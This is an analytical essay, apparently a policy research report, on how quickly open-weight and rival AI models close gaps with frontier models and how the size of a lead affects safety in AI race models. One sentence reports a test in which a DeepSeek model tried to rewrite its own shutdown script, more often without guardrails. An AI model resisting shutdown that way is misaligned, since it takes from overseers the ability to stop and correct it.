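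Among the industries here, AI most resembles memory chips in the 1980s and early 1990s. New generations arrive quickly, followers can work on the next one before matching the current one, and anyone with enough money can buy most of the equipment. The resemblance suggests that well-funded rivals will stay close to the leader whether or not a paradigm is exhausted, but that a lead could last much longer once one developer invests several times as much as the others year after year, as Samsung did.

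Chinese AI developers can copy software and methods much more easily than SMIC can copy a chip factory, but they depend on a restricted supply of advanced chips. If the current paradigm slows because better algorithms become harder to find, they should get closer to the leader in test scores. If further progress depends mainly on more compute, their lag may persist, as SMIC's has, even as progress becomes harder for the leader too.

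## Whether AI gaps closed as earlier paradigms matured

AI's history is short, but for almost a year the best models barely improved, and open-weight models nearly caught up soon afterwards. Open-weight models have also caught up quickly while the best models were improving fast, so gaps can close without a mature paradigm. Most of this evidence is about closed models' lead over open-weight ones.

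### Three eras of catching up

Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and ask how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model in each era. They use different tests for each era because developers improve on a popular test until it no longer separates good models from better ones, and everyone switches to a harder one.

| Era | Tests | First closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Time taken |
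|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling, 2022–2024 | GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval (short programs), TriviaQA (facts), MMLU-Pro | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1-405B | About 17 months |
| Reasoning, 2024–2025 | Harder questions, including AIME and Humanity's Last Exam | o1-preview | DeepSeek R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months |
| Agents, from 2025 | Terminal-Bench 2.1, BrowseComp-Plus, τ³-banking, DeepSWE (programming, research and office work) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
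| | | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

On each test, the era's best result counts as 100, and every other result is a percentage of it. If the best model answers 80 percent of the questions correctly and another answers 60 percent, the second model scores 75. A model's overall score is the unweighted average of its scores on the era's tests.

The first era began with a gap of 35.8 points between GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 75.7, and Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 39.9. The second began with a gap of 12.1 points between OpenAI's first reasoning model and DeepSeek's R1. The two gaps are on different scales because both the tests and the models that define a score of 100 had changed.

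Cloutier and colleagues find that open-weight models take half as long to catch up in each new era. The catch-up time did halve between the first era and the second, from about 17 months (counting from GPT-3.5 Turbo's launch in March 2023) to 8.5. In the agent era, it fell by a further 44 percent if that era starts with Opus 4.5, or 29 percent if it starts with GPT-5.2.

They also describe a cycle in which a closed laboratory finds a new approach and jumps ahead, its rivals work out the main advances and copy them, and the gap reopens when a laboratory finds another approach. OpenAI released o1-preview only seven weeks after Llama 3.1-405B had closed the first gap.

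A lab can close a gap in this sense and still trail the leader. DeepSeek V3 nearly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, scoring 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5, but OpenAI had moved on to reasoning models three months earlier. When DeepSeek's updated R1 matched o1-preview in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were already ahead of both.

### The same history on one scale

Epoch AI scores models from all three eras on a single index, which doesn't show the repeated halving. By the index's central estimates, open-weight models took 16 months to match GPT-4, 4.3 months to match o1-preview, 4.4 months to match Opus 4.5 and about seven months to match GPT-5.2. GPT-5 had already reached Opus 4.5's score in August 2025, and open-weight models took eight months to match it.

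The gap in the first era is the hardest to estimate. On Epoch's index, Llama 2 70B was level with GPT-3.5 Turbo in the summer of 2023, but Cloutier and colleagues put Llama 2 35.8 points behind on their tests. GPT-4, which came out in the same month as GPT-3.5 Turbo, was well ahead of both. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on open-weight models, cites a 2024 estimate that these models were 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task.

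Epoch's scores also show how the gap to the current leader changed. In the table below, the time lag is the time since a closed model first scored higher than the best open-weight one. The scores are from September 2026, and a few differ from those given earlier because they have been revised. The gaps are calculated from unrounded scores.

| Date and new model | Best closed score | Best open-weight score | Score gap | Time lag |
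|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023, GPT-4 | 126.2 | 109.7 | 16.5 | Unknown |
| July 2024, Llama 3.1-405B | 130.0 | 129.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 months |
| September 2024, o1-mini | 136.6 | 129.0 | 7.7 | 2.8 months |
| January 2025, DeepSeek R1 | 142.7 | 139.7 | 3.0 | 1.1 months |
| June 2026, Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 151.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 months |
| July 2026, Kimi K3 | 162.5 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 months |

The first two rows are the best evidence from AI's history that gaps close when the frontier advances slowly. The best score rose by only 0.3 points from GPT-4's release to February 2024, and had risen by less than 4 points by July 2024. The best open-weight score rose by 19 points from February 2023 to July 2024, or about 14 points a year.

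The gap between the frontier and open-weight models was 1 point in July 2024. If the frontier had risen 14 points a year, as it has since September 2024, and open-weight models had improved exactly as they did, the gap would have been about 16 points, much the same as at the start. If the frontier had risen 6 points a year in the same scenario, the average for models without reasoning, the gap would have been about 5 points. These figures probably overstate the effect of the slowdown, because a faster frontier might have given followers better models to learn from.

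OpenAI's lead over Anthropic disappeared in the same period. GPT-4 was almost 7 points ahead of Claude 2 in July 2023, but by February 2024 Claude 3 Opus scored slightly higher than GPT-4.

The later closings fit the hypothesis less well. R1 cut the gap to 3 points in January 2025, when the reasoning paradigm was new and the frontier had just risen by more than 12 points in six months. Most of the narrowing in the summer of 2026 came from Kimi K3, which was released on 16 July and scored more than 5 points above the previous best open-weight model. The closed record stayed at 162.5 from 9 June until at least mid-August, but at its usual pace the frontier would have gained only 1.4 points before K3's release.

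### Whether training on text had reached a plateau

The hypothesis applies only if progress at the frontier slowed because the paradigm was being exhausted. In late 2024, many researchers believed that it was.

Hu and Tong (2024) reported in *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early advocate of scaling, thought the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Three of their sources said researchers at major laboratories had met delays and disappointing results while trying to build a model that outperformed GPT-4, which was then nearly two years old. Developers had used up the easily accessible data, and power shortages had interrupted training runs. It could also take months to find out how good the model from a large run would be.

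Sutskever repeated the argument about data in December, comparing training data to fossil fuels (Maginative's *Ilya Sutskever Signals the End of Current AI Training Methods*). Two months later OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model that many people found disappointing. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

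According to Epoch AI, OpenAI then probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 and still got better results on many useful tasks by doing more post-training. It could in principle have given GPT-4.5 that extra training, but this takes many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a larger model. So a developer may stop scaling a method that still works because another offers more for the same money.

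Cloutier and colleagues remarked that OpenAI built GPT-4's successors to be cheaper and faster, which also suggests a change of priorities. This doesn't fully explain the slow period, because Hu and Tong's sources described attempts to build something stronger that had gone badly. Both could have happened at once. Hardware may have contributed too, since much larger training runs had to wait for larger data centres.

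The timing also doesn't fit a simple plateau well. On Epoch AI's index, the flat period ended in early 2024. The best non-reasoning model gained almost 8 points between February and October of that year, and GPT-4.5 added another 3. Headlines about a plateau appeared after a year of faster progress. Non-reasoning models were still improving, although returns to compute could have been falling if developers were getting more from better data and methods.

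Pretraining has continued to contribute since. Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind credited Gemini 3 Pro to improvements in both pretraining and later training. In November 2025, the model scored 7 points higher than the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Interconnects notes that few people were using Gemini 3 for agents despite its outstanding scores, so the gain in usefulness may have been smaller.

### How the old paradigm feeds the new one

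A separate difficulty is that pretraining affects how much a developer gains from reinforcement learning. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this in chess, where a computer can check every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then trained them on puzzles with reinforcement learning. They compared 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning.

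Models pretrained for longer did better after the same amount of reinforcement learning and improved faster during it. The gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. A language model with a billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics.

Pretraining still had diminishing returns. As the total budget of the 20-million-parameter model grew, the best share to allocate to reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 percent. These models are tiny by frontier standards, so the percentages probably won't hold for larger ones, but the interaction is plausible there.

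A slowdown in one paradigm may shorten the catch-up in the next, which would help explain why R1 appeared so soon after o1-preview. DeepSeek trained R1 from the base model of V3, and V3 had nearly caught up with GPT-4o on the tests of the earlier paradigm. If the frontier had kept rising quickly in 2023, V3 and R1 might both have been further behind, though one example isn't enough to establish that a slowdown has this effect.

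### Returns to reinforcement learning

The philosopher Toby Ord has made the best-known argument that the reasoning paradigm is approaching exhaustion. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, which he wrote in November 2025, starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. One shows how scores on AIME rose with more reinforcement learning, and the other shows how they rose when the model had more compute to think before answering.

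Giving the model 100 times as much compute for thinking raised its score from about 20 to 80 percent. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. The training curve for o1 and o3 is consistent with this estimate, rising from about 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase.

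Developers could make such increases because they started with almost no reinforcement learning. Suppose pretraining uses 1 unit of compute and reinforcement learning uses 0.01. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1, or about 9%. Once reinforcement learning also uses 1 unit, the same tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11, or 5.5 times as much. A chart from the developer xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached this point in July 2025. Ord expected one or two more jumps in reasoning ability from easy scaling, after which further gains would be much harder.

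Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that long answers account for much of the benefit of reinforcement learning, but is cautious about the 10,000-fold figure because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis and Ord had to estimate slopes from a few points. Better methods can also make the slope steeper. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe had more than twice the slope of DeepSeek's, although the experiments used much less compute than o1 or o3.

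Poor returns to reinforcement learning would help followers by making leads smaller. On Ord's figures, ten times as much reinforcement learning adds about 15 percentage points on AIME in the middle of the curve. If the slope were twice as steep, it would add about 30. So if Ord is too pessimistic about the returns, the same advantage in compute produces a larger score gap.

Reinforcement learning took little compute at first, which probably helped followers more than any exhaustion of an earlier paradigm did. Khatri and colleagues note that DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early version of R1, with 100,000 processor-hours of reinforcement learning, less than 4 percent of the compute for pretraining. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3. A new approach is easy to copy when it takes little compute to try, which fits Perez's theory that barriers to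 entry are low at the start of a technology. Later attempts to match the leader take more compute. They are also risky for developers that can only run small experiments, because Khatri and colleagues found that methods that look better in small runs can be worse in large ones.

Gains from reinforcement learning could also run out if it mainly draws out abilities that a model already has. Cheng and colleagues found mixed evidence for this. After training on mathematics, models usually solved more problems on the first attempt than they had before, but often fewer within 1,024 attempts, perhaps because their range of strategies had narrowed. But on one planning task that the original model rarely solved, the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34 to 51 percent. About 13 percent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the original model's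 16 attempts at the same question. It's too early to say when reinforcement learning will stop adding anything new.

### Where overall progress stands

Overall, AI progress shows no sign of exhaustion. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Extending the faster trend to mid-November 2026 gives a score of 168, with a 90 percent range of 164.5 to 174.1. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month, at the top of the range. Revisions to the index may account for two or three of the extra 6 points, but even 171 would be above the trend.

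Ord's forecast is therefore hard to judge from the index. The frontier has risen by about 20 points since he made it, but developers also improved pretraining, let models run longer before answering and trained them to use tools. Returns to one kind of training could have fallen steeply without slowing the frontier's overall rise.

The acceleration since 2024 also does not appear in every measure. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), progress sped up on three of four measures when reasoning models arrived: the general index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score. After an initial jump, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts at unusual machine-learning problems without outside tools, which is not what developers have been training for. Epoch warns that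 the faster measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers.

Open-weight models also did badly on WeirdML, where none had matched o1-preview's score eleven months after its release. On the general index, R1 had passed o1-preview within five months. The gap therefore closed fastest on the kinds of task that were easiest to train for.

### Other explanations for the catch-up

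More spending by followers explains at least part of the first closing. Llama 3.1-405B reached a level similar to GPT-4's 16 months later, but Meta needed about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train it, compared with outside estimates of around 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4. Followers' models have continued to grow. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) lists Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters, 40 times the size of Llama 2 70B, though Kimi uses only some of its parameters for each token. If followers' budgets had stayed at their 2023 level, slow progress at the frontier would probably have closed much less of the gap.

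Distillation works in both young and mature paradigms. Lambert says in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026) that it probably accounts for much of the catching up, but is less useful now that models learn more from their own attempts. That would make catch-up slower in the later eras. But the distillation campaigns alleged in 2026 were far larger than any reported before, so the total effect may still have grown.

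Leaders also change what they work on. OpenAI and Google led the reasoning era. Anthropic never competed for first place on that era's tests, according to Cloutier and colleagues, because it was turning Claude into a coding agent, and it went on to begin the next era. A laboratory that seems to have lost its lead on the old tests may be building a lead in something they don't measure.

Benchmark ceilings affect score gaps more than catch-up times. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* describes MMLU, an older multiple-choice test, as effectively saturated once o1 scored 91.8 percent. On SWE-bench Verified, the best score rose from 49 percent in October 2024 to 97 percent in July 2026. Such ceilings may help explain why V3 came within 1.4 points of GPT-4o. But GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 75.7 on the first era's scale, and Kimi K2.6 matched Opus 4.5 at just 56.3 on the third era's. Both scores are well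 below 100, so ceilings can't explain how quickly followers reached them.

Faster releases could explain some of the apparent speed-up. OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 213 days on average in the first era, every 120 days in the second, and every 51 days in the agent era. When a leader releases smaller improvements more often, a follower can match each model sooner without getting closer to the leader's newest one.

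Cloutier and colleagues address the objection that longer safety testing now makes followers look closer than they are. They reply that such delays are not new. By their estimate, Anthropic held Mythos for about 114 days before it released Fable, roughly half of GPT-4's delay. Including these delays would lengthen catch-up times most in the first era, so the delays don't explain why catch-up times have been shorter since then.

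The boundaries of the eras are the most serious weakness. Cloutier and colleagues chose them after they knew which models had mattered. They start the agent era with Opus 4.5 because it was reliable enough for real work, though GPT-5.2 did better on their own tests. Anthropic had released Claude Code to the public six months before Opus 4.5. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration in overall progress to April 2024, five months before o1-preview. Because there are only three eras, moving the start of one by a few months is enough to break the pattern of halving.

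### Whether the gap has grown since January 2025

The 17-benchmark study found that the lag had grown since R1, while Cloutier and colleagues found faster catch-up. Both can be true, because Cloutier and colleagues measured only how long it took to match the first model of each era, while the 17-benchmark study tracked the lag across many score thresholds.

Scores on Epoch's index are consistent with much of what both found. After R1, the score gap widened from 3.0 points to 11.5 in June 2026, and the time lag grew from about one month to almost seven. Kimi K3, which came out after the 17-benchmark study, then narrowed the gap to 5.2 points and the lag to 4.4 months. The gap could widen even though open-weight models matched Opus 4.5 in under five months, because closed developers had moved well beyond that model.

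In February 2026, Lambert described the lag behind closed laboratories as steady at about six months, and he expected six to nine months to remain normal. He suggested that performance might rise only with the logarithm of compute, which would explain why the closed laboratories' lead was not bigger. That explanation doesn't require a paradigm to be exhausted, because each doubling of compute would raise performance by the same amount throughout.

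The finding that the gap grew also depends on measuring from January 2025, just after R1 came out. The gap has changed more between one strong open-weight release and the next than it has through any long-term trend these studies have found.

The history, mainly from 2023 and 2024, gives some support to the idea that slow progress at the frontier narrows the score gap. This evidence doesn't establish that exhaustion was the cause, because followers' budgets were growing quickly and OpenAI had partly chosen to make cheaper models. The history also doesn't include a paradigm that ran out with nothing to replace it. The flat period after GPT-4 ended in less than a year, and a new paradigm arrived within two months of Llama 3.1-405B. A longer slowdown in which followers' spending stayed roughly constant would be a much better test.

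## How the size of a lead affects a race

When a gap closes, developers may change how hard they work and how carefully they test their models. A leader with rivals close behind has a reason to cut corners, but a follower that has caught up may have less reason to take risks. Most theoretical models of these effects measure a lead by how much caution it allows the leader. Caution usually takes time, so the time lag is more relevant than the score gap.

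### Giving up safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

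Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and sees a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower has no reason to overtake as long as

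s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ / e

The leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity (Δ / e), up to a maximum of 1. With enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.4, its safety level is 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. If the lead shrinks to 0.2, the chance of disaster rises to 75 percent. At the same enmity, a leader with a lead of 0.8 or more takes full precautions.

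Full precautions use up one unit of capability, so the lead can also be expressed in months. If full precautions took ten months, a lead of 0.4 would be four months, and the leader would spend five months on safety. It can spend longer on safety than the length of its lead because the follower would have to be very reckless to overtake it.

Armstrong and colleagues also vary what the teams know. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

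| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A race is safer when teams don't know where they stand, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would be worth the risk. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the most risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. If every team also knows the others' capabilities, two closely matched strong teams are enough to make the race dangerous.

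In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. State i beats state j with probability

exp(m kᵢ) / (exp(m kᵢ) + exp(m kⱼ))

where k is capability minus safety and m is how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.1 in k gives a 52 percent chance of winning if m is 1, 65 percent if m is 6 and more than 99 percent if m is 50. Races are usually more dangerous when m is high, because a small sacrifice of safety then buys a large improvement in the odds.

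Luck also affects whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities. Rivals may compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they learn that they are close. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, open knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge until m reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that.

### When catching up makes a race safer

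Although close races have been more dangerous in the cases discussed so far, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that they can be safer if the rivals are bitter enemies and the follower is fairly capable. When such a follower is far behind, it will probably lose if it waits, so it may deploy a technology before learning how to use it safely. Once it has caught up, it can wait without such a high risk of losing.

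A simple example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a disaster does the follower 1 unit of harm, and losing the race does somewhat less. If the follower waits, it loses 80 percent of the time when it is behind and 50 percent when it is level. If it rushes, there is a 30 percent chance of disaster.

| Follower | Cost of losing | Chance of winning if it rushes | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of rushing | Better choice |
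|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind, capable, bitter rivalry | 0.9 | 50% | 0.72 | 0.48 | Rush |
| Behind, capable, mild rivalry | 0.3 | 50% | 0.24 | 0.36 | Wait |
| Behind, weak, bitter rivalry | 0.9 | 10% | 0.72 | 0.84 | Wait |
| Level, bitter rivalry | 0.9 | 50% | 0.45 | 0.48 | Wait |

The danger is greatest when the gap is intermediate, so that the follower is close enough to win by taking risks but too far behind to win safely. The size of the gap also affects whether some agreements can work. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyzes a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of leading are high, such rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is moderate.

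*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some support to the idea that falling behind makes people reckless. It analysed the choices of 338 participants who raced in pairs. A safe choice moved a player one step forward. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but raised the risk of a setback at the end.

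Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, although the researchers had predicted they would be. Players' attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. In a later, exploratory analysis, players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. The most reliable predictor of that choice was whether the opponent had just made it.

A lead made players more careful if they had just played safe, but this effect was barely significant, and it lost significance when the analysis left out first-round choices. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Setbacks hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment can't show how people behave when a disaster would hurt everyone.

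### Why level rivals may work hardest

The size of a gap can affect competitors' effort differently from their caution. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) models industries with two firms each, where each innovation lowers a firm's costs by one step. A follower has to draw level before it can take the lead. How much research a firm does depends on the extra profit it would gain from the next step, not on its total profit.

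Suppose customers see two firms' products as interchangeable, and each step cuts costs by about 12 percent. If the firms are level, they undercut each other until neither makes a profit. A firm one step ahead keeps 12 percent of the industry's revenue as profit, and a firm two steps ahead keeps 22 percent. The next step is therefore worth 12 percentage points to a level firm and 10 to a firm one step ahead. A firm one step behind earns nothing at first from its next step, which only lets it compete for the lead.

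Intense competition pushes evenly matched firms to try to pull ahead but can discourage followers. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) looked for both effects in data on 311 firms listed in London from 1973 to 1994. As competition increased, the number of patents, weighted by citations, first rose and then fell. Leaders and followers were also further apart, on average, in more competitive industries.

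These results are consistent with Lerner's finding that followers innovated more in disk drives, because a follower in that industry could win a large market share with one better product. AI resembles disk drives in this respect. A follower doesn't have to match the leader's current AI system before working on something better, so followers are probably less discouraged than in the step-by-step model.

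In that model, a little copying usually speeds up innovation, because it draws rivals level with leaders, who work hardest when the race is even. But if copying is too easy, nobody earns enough from an innovation to pay for it. AI followers take months to copy an advance, which leaves the leader some time to profit, so copying may be one reason the frontier moves so fast.

### Three ways for a race to tighten

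A plateau changes both the size of the lead and its value. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, the leader's caution depends on the ratio between them. If the next step brings only a small improvement, losing matters less, so enmity (e) falls.

| What happens to the race | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| The next step is worth half as much and the lead stays the same | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
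| The lead and the value of the next step both halve | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| The lead shrinks faster than the value of the next step | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| The lead shrinks, but everyone expects a valuable new paradigm | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 |

When progress plateaus, the leader's lead in months can grow even if the gap in scores stays the same. If safety work takes a fixed number of months, the leader has more time to do it before followers catch up. If followers catch up completely, the leader has no such time, and caution depends on whether anyone still thinks the next step is worth a risk.

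Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, give another reason why a plateau might calm a race. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI, and both risk a disaster when the frontier gets ahead of safety research. If the risk of disaster is constant whenever that happens, two thresholds determine what the firms do:

lower threshold = (1 − g)(α − β), upper threshold = (1 − g)α

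Here α is how fast a firm's own progress raises its profit, β is how fast its rival's progress lowers it, and g is the speed of safety research relative to full-speed development. Below the lower threshold, firms that start level can't sustain permanent restraint. Between the two thresholds, they may race or hold back together, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above the upper threshold, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would do better to slow down briefly.

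If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. A disaster risk of 0.4 is below both, which is too low for restraint. If a plateau halves the commercial value of progress, α and β fall to 1 and 0.5, and the thresholds fall to 0.25 and 0.5. A risk of 0.4 is then between the thresholds, so restraint is possible but not guaranteed.

A plateau may intensify the race because a developer that was hopelessly behind in the old paradigm may be a serious contender for the next one. A race between two developers can then become a race among five. In Armstrong and colleagues' example, that change raises the chance of disaster from 0 to 60 percent, even if nobody knows who is best placed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also finds that each laboratory has a stronger reason to race when there are more laboratories.

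Gan's model suggests that a tie between laboratories is not dangerous in itself. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, they would all slow to the pace they would have chosen together, because none could get ahead and each would bear the full risk its own research added. A plateau would come close to this if every laboratory had the same methods and none had a promising secret, but not if several were secretly testing new paradigms.

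Gaps that close while progress stays fast are probably more dangerous, because the lead is small but the next step is still valuable. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive when a technology builds on an existing one, because developers can predict what extra effort will achieve. The leading American laboratories were in roughly this position in late 2026. Catching up might still lead a follower that had been gambling to take fewer risks, but only if it was both bitter and capable to begin with.

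A new paradigm that one developer may reach first is less decisive at first. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in 1939 and 1940, when physicists were still publishing important results, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the uncertainty had fallen sharply, and American spending on the bomb then rose. Similarly, a laboratory gains little by rushing into an AI method that may not work. Once a rival shows that the method works, as OpenAI did with o1, other well-funded laboratories are behind but can catch up quickly. The follower in the example above chose to rush when it was in that position.

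Secrecy makes this stage harder to manage. Fudenberg and Koh find that, at intermediate levels of risk, firms can sustain restraint only if they deploy new capabilities soon after developing them. With a long delay, a firm can build a large lead before its rival notices. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, calculates from a METR chart that Anthropic's internal models averaged about 5 points ahead of its public ones from late February to late September 2026. Rivals could not have measured that difference from the public models.

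### What developers did in 2025 and 2026

The average interval between OpenAI and Anthropic releases fell from 213 days in the early scaling era to 51. This fits the prediction that evenly matched rivals work harder, but it overstates how much progress sped up. At roughly the early pace of 6 points a year on Epoch AI's index, the frontier would rise 3.5 points in 213 days. At the later pace of 14 points a year, it would rise 2 points in 51 days. Releases came four times as often, but the frontier moved only a little more than twice as fast. More compute and a new paradigm could explain that increase without any change in rivalry.

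Testing times support the race models more clearly, at least in 2025. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months but gave testers only days to evaluate o3, according to *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report. Sources attributed the change to competition from Meta, Google and xAI. The Financial Times spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

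OpenAI had a long lead when it tested GPT-4 and a much shorter one by April 2025, when it released o3, so Armstrong and colleagues' formula predicts the direction of the change. But o3 may also have needed less testing, because it extended a method that OpenAI had already released in o1, while GPT-4 was a large and unfamiliar advance.

The pattern did not hold in 2026. The leaders were close together, but Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic held Mythos for about 114 days before releasing Fable. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the US government wanted time to assess it. None of these race models includes a government that can delay a release.

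*AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026), an article from a small news site, reports that Anthropic weakened its safety policy in February under competitive pressure, and that OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement learning run in August of the same year after researchers gave GPT-6 Astra the highest cybersecurity risk rating. The pause fits Fudenberg and Koh's model better than Armstrong and colleagues', because in Fudenberg and Koh's model a higher risk of disaster can make firms hold back even when neither leads.

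In September, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI publicly backed a call to slow down from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Their companies' behaviour changed less than their public positions. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed that month, requires safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, and Gan's model predicts that it won't slow the race. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released record or near-record models within eight days of each other.

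Taken literally, Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts less caution than real developers show. If full precautions took six months, a leader eight days ahead, with enmity of 0.8, would choose a safety level of about 0.05. It would spend roughly ten days on precautions and cause a disaster about 95 percent of the time. Real developers are more careful partly because they don't expect a single release to decide the race. The lead changes hands every few weeks, so a company that delays one model can still win with the next.

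A long delay before release doesn't necessarily slow the race either. A company can use a new model in its own research while testing it for the public, and so develop its next model just as fast.

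## What the lag of open-weight models means for the spread of capabilities

The developer of a closed model can withdraw it, ban a user or add a filter after finding a problem. Once a model's weights are public, nobody can do any of this reliably, because people can copy the file, remove the safeguards and run the model on private machines. The lag of open-weight models is therefore the time between a capability's first appearance and its availability to anyone with the hardware. AISI describes this lag as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models.

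*DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports a test by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 percent of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12 percent of the time with them. Someone who downloads a model gets it without those guardrails.

### Downloading a model and running it

Downloading a model costs very little, but the largest ones don't fit in an ordinary computer's memory. Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October 2026, has 816 billion parameters, which take up 816 gigabytes at one byte each. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running it on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need six such computers at the same precision.

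Such a setup is also slow. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion parameters for each token, and each computer reads its memory at 1.2 terabytes per second. If the two computers take turns, they can generate at most about 29 tokens a second, so a job that needs 10 million output tokens would take about four days.

Most people would rent the hardware instead, through hosting companies that sell access to open-weight models by the token, often cheaply. At developers' list prices, a 100-million-token attempt at one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far. A hosting company can turn away a suspicious customer, but the customer can try another company or buy the hardware.

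Capabilities take longer to reach home computers. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

Publishing a model's weights gives everyone the same model, but not the same amount of compute to run it. A small criminal group and an intelligence agency can both run the model, but the agency can afford to run thousands of copies at once.

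### Ceilings and thresholds

The effect of a paradigm's exhaustion on the spread of a capability depends on how the capability is useful. Fogelson and colleagues distinguish uses with a ceiling, uses without one, and dangers that begin at a fixed threshold.

A company that sorts invoices with AI gains almost nothing from a stronger model once its current one rarely makes mistakes. Lambert observes that many companies set up an open model that performs well enough and never replace it. Open-weight models should become good enough for this kind of work whether or not the frontier slows down, unless exhaustion of the paradigm stops their progress too.

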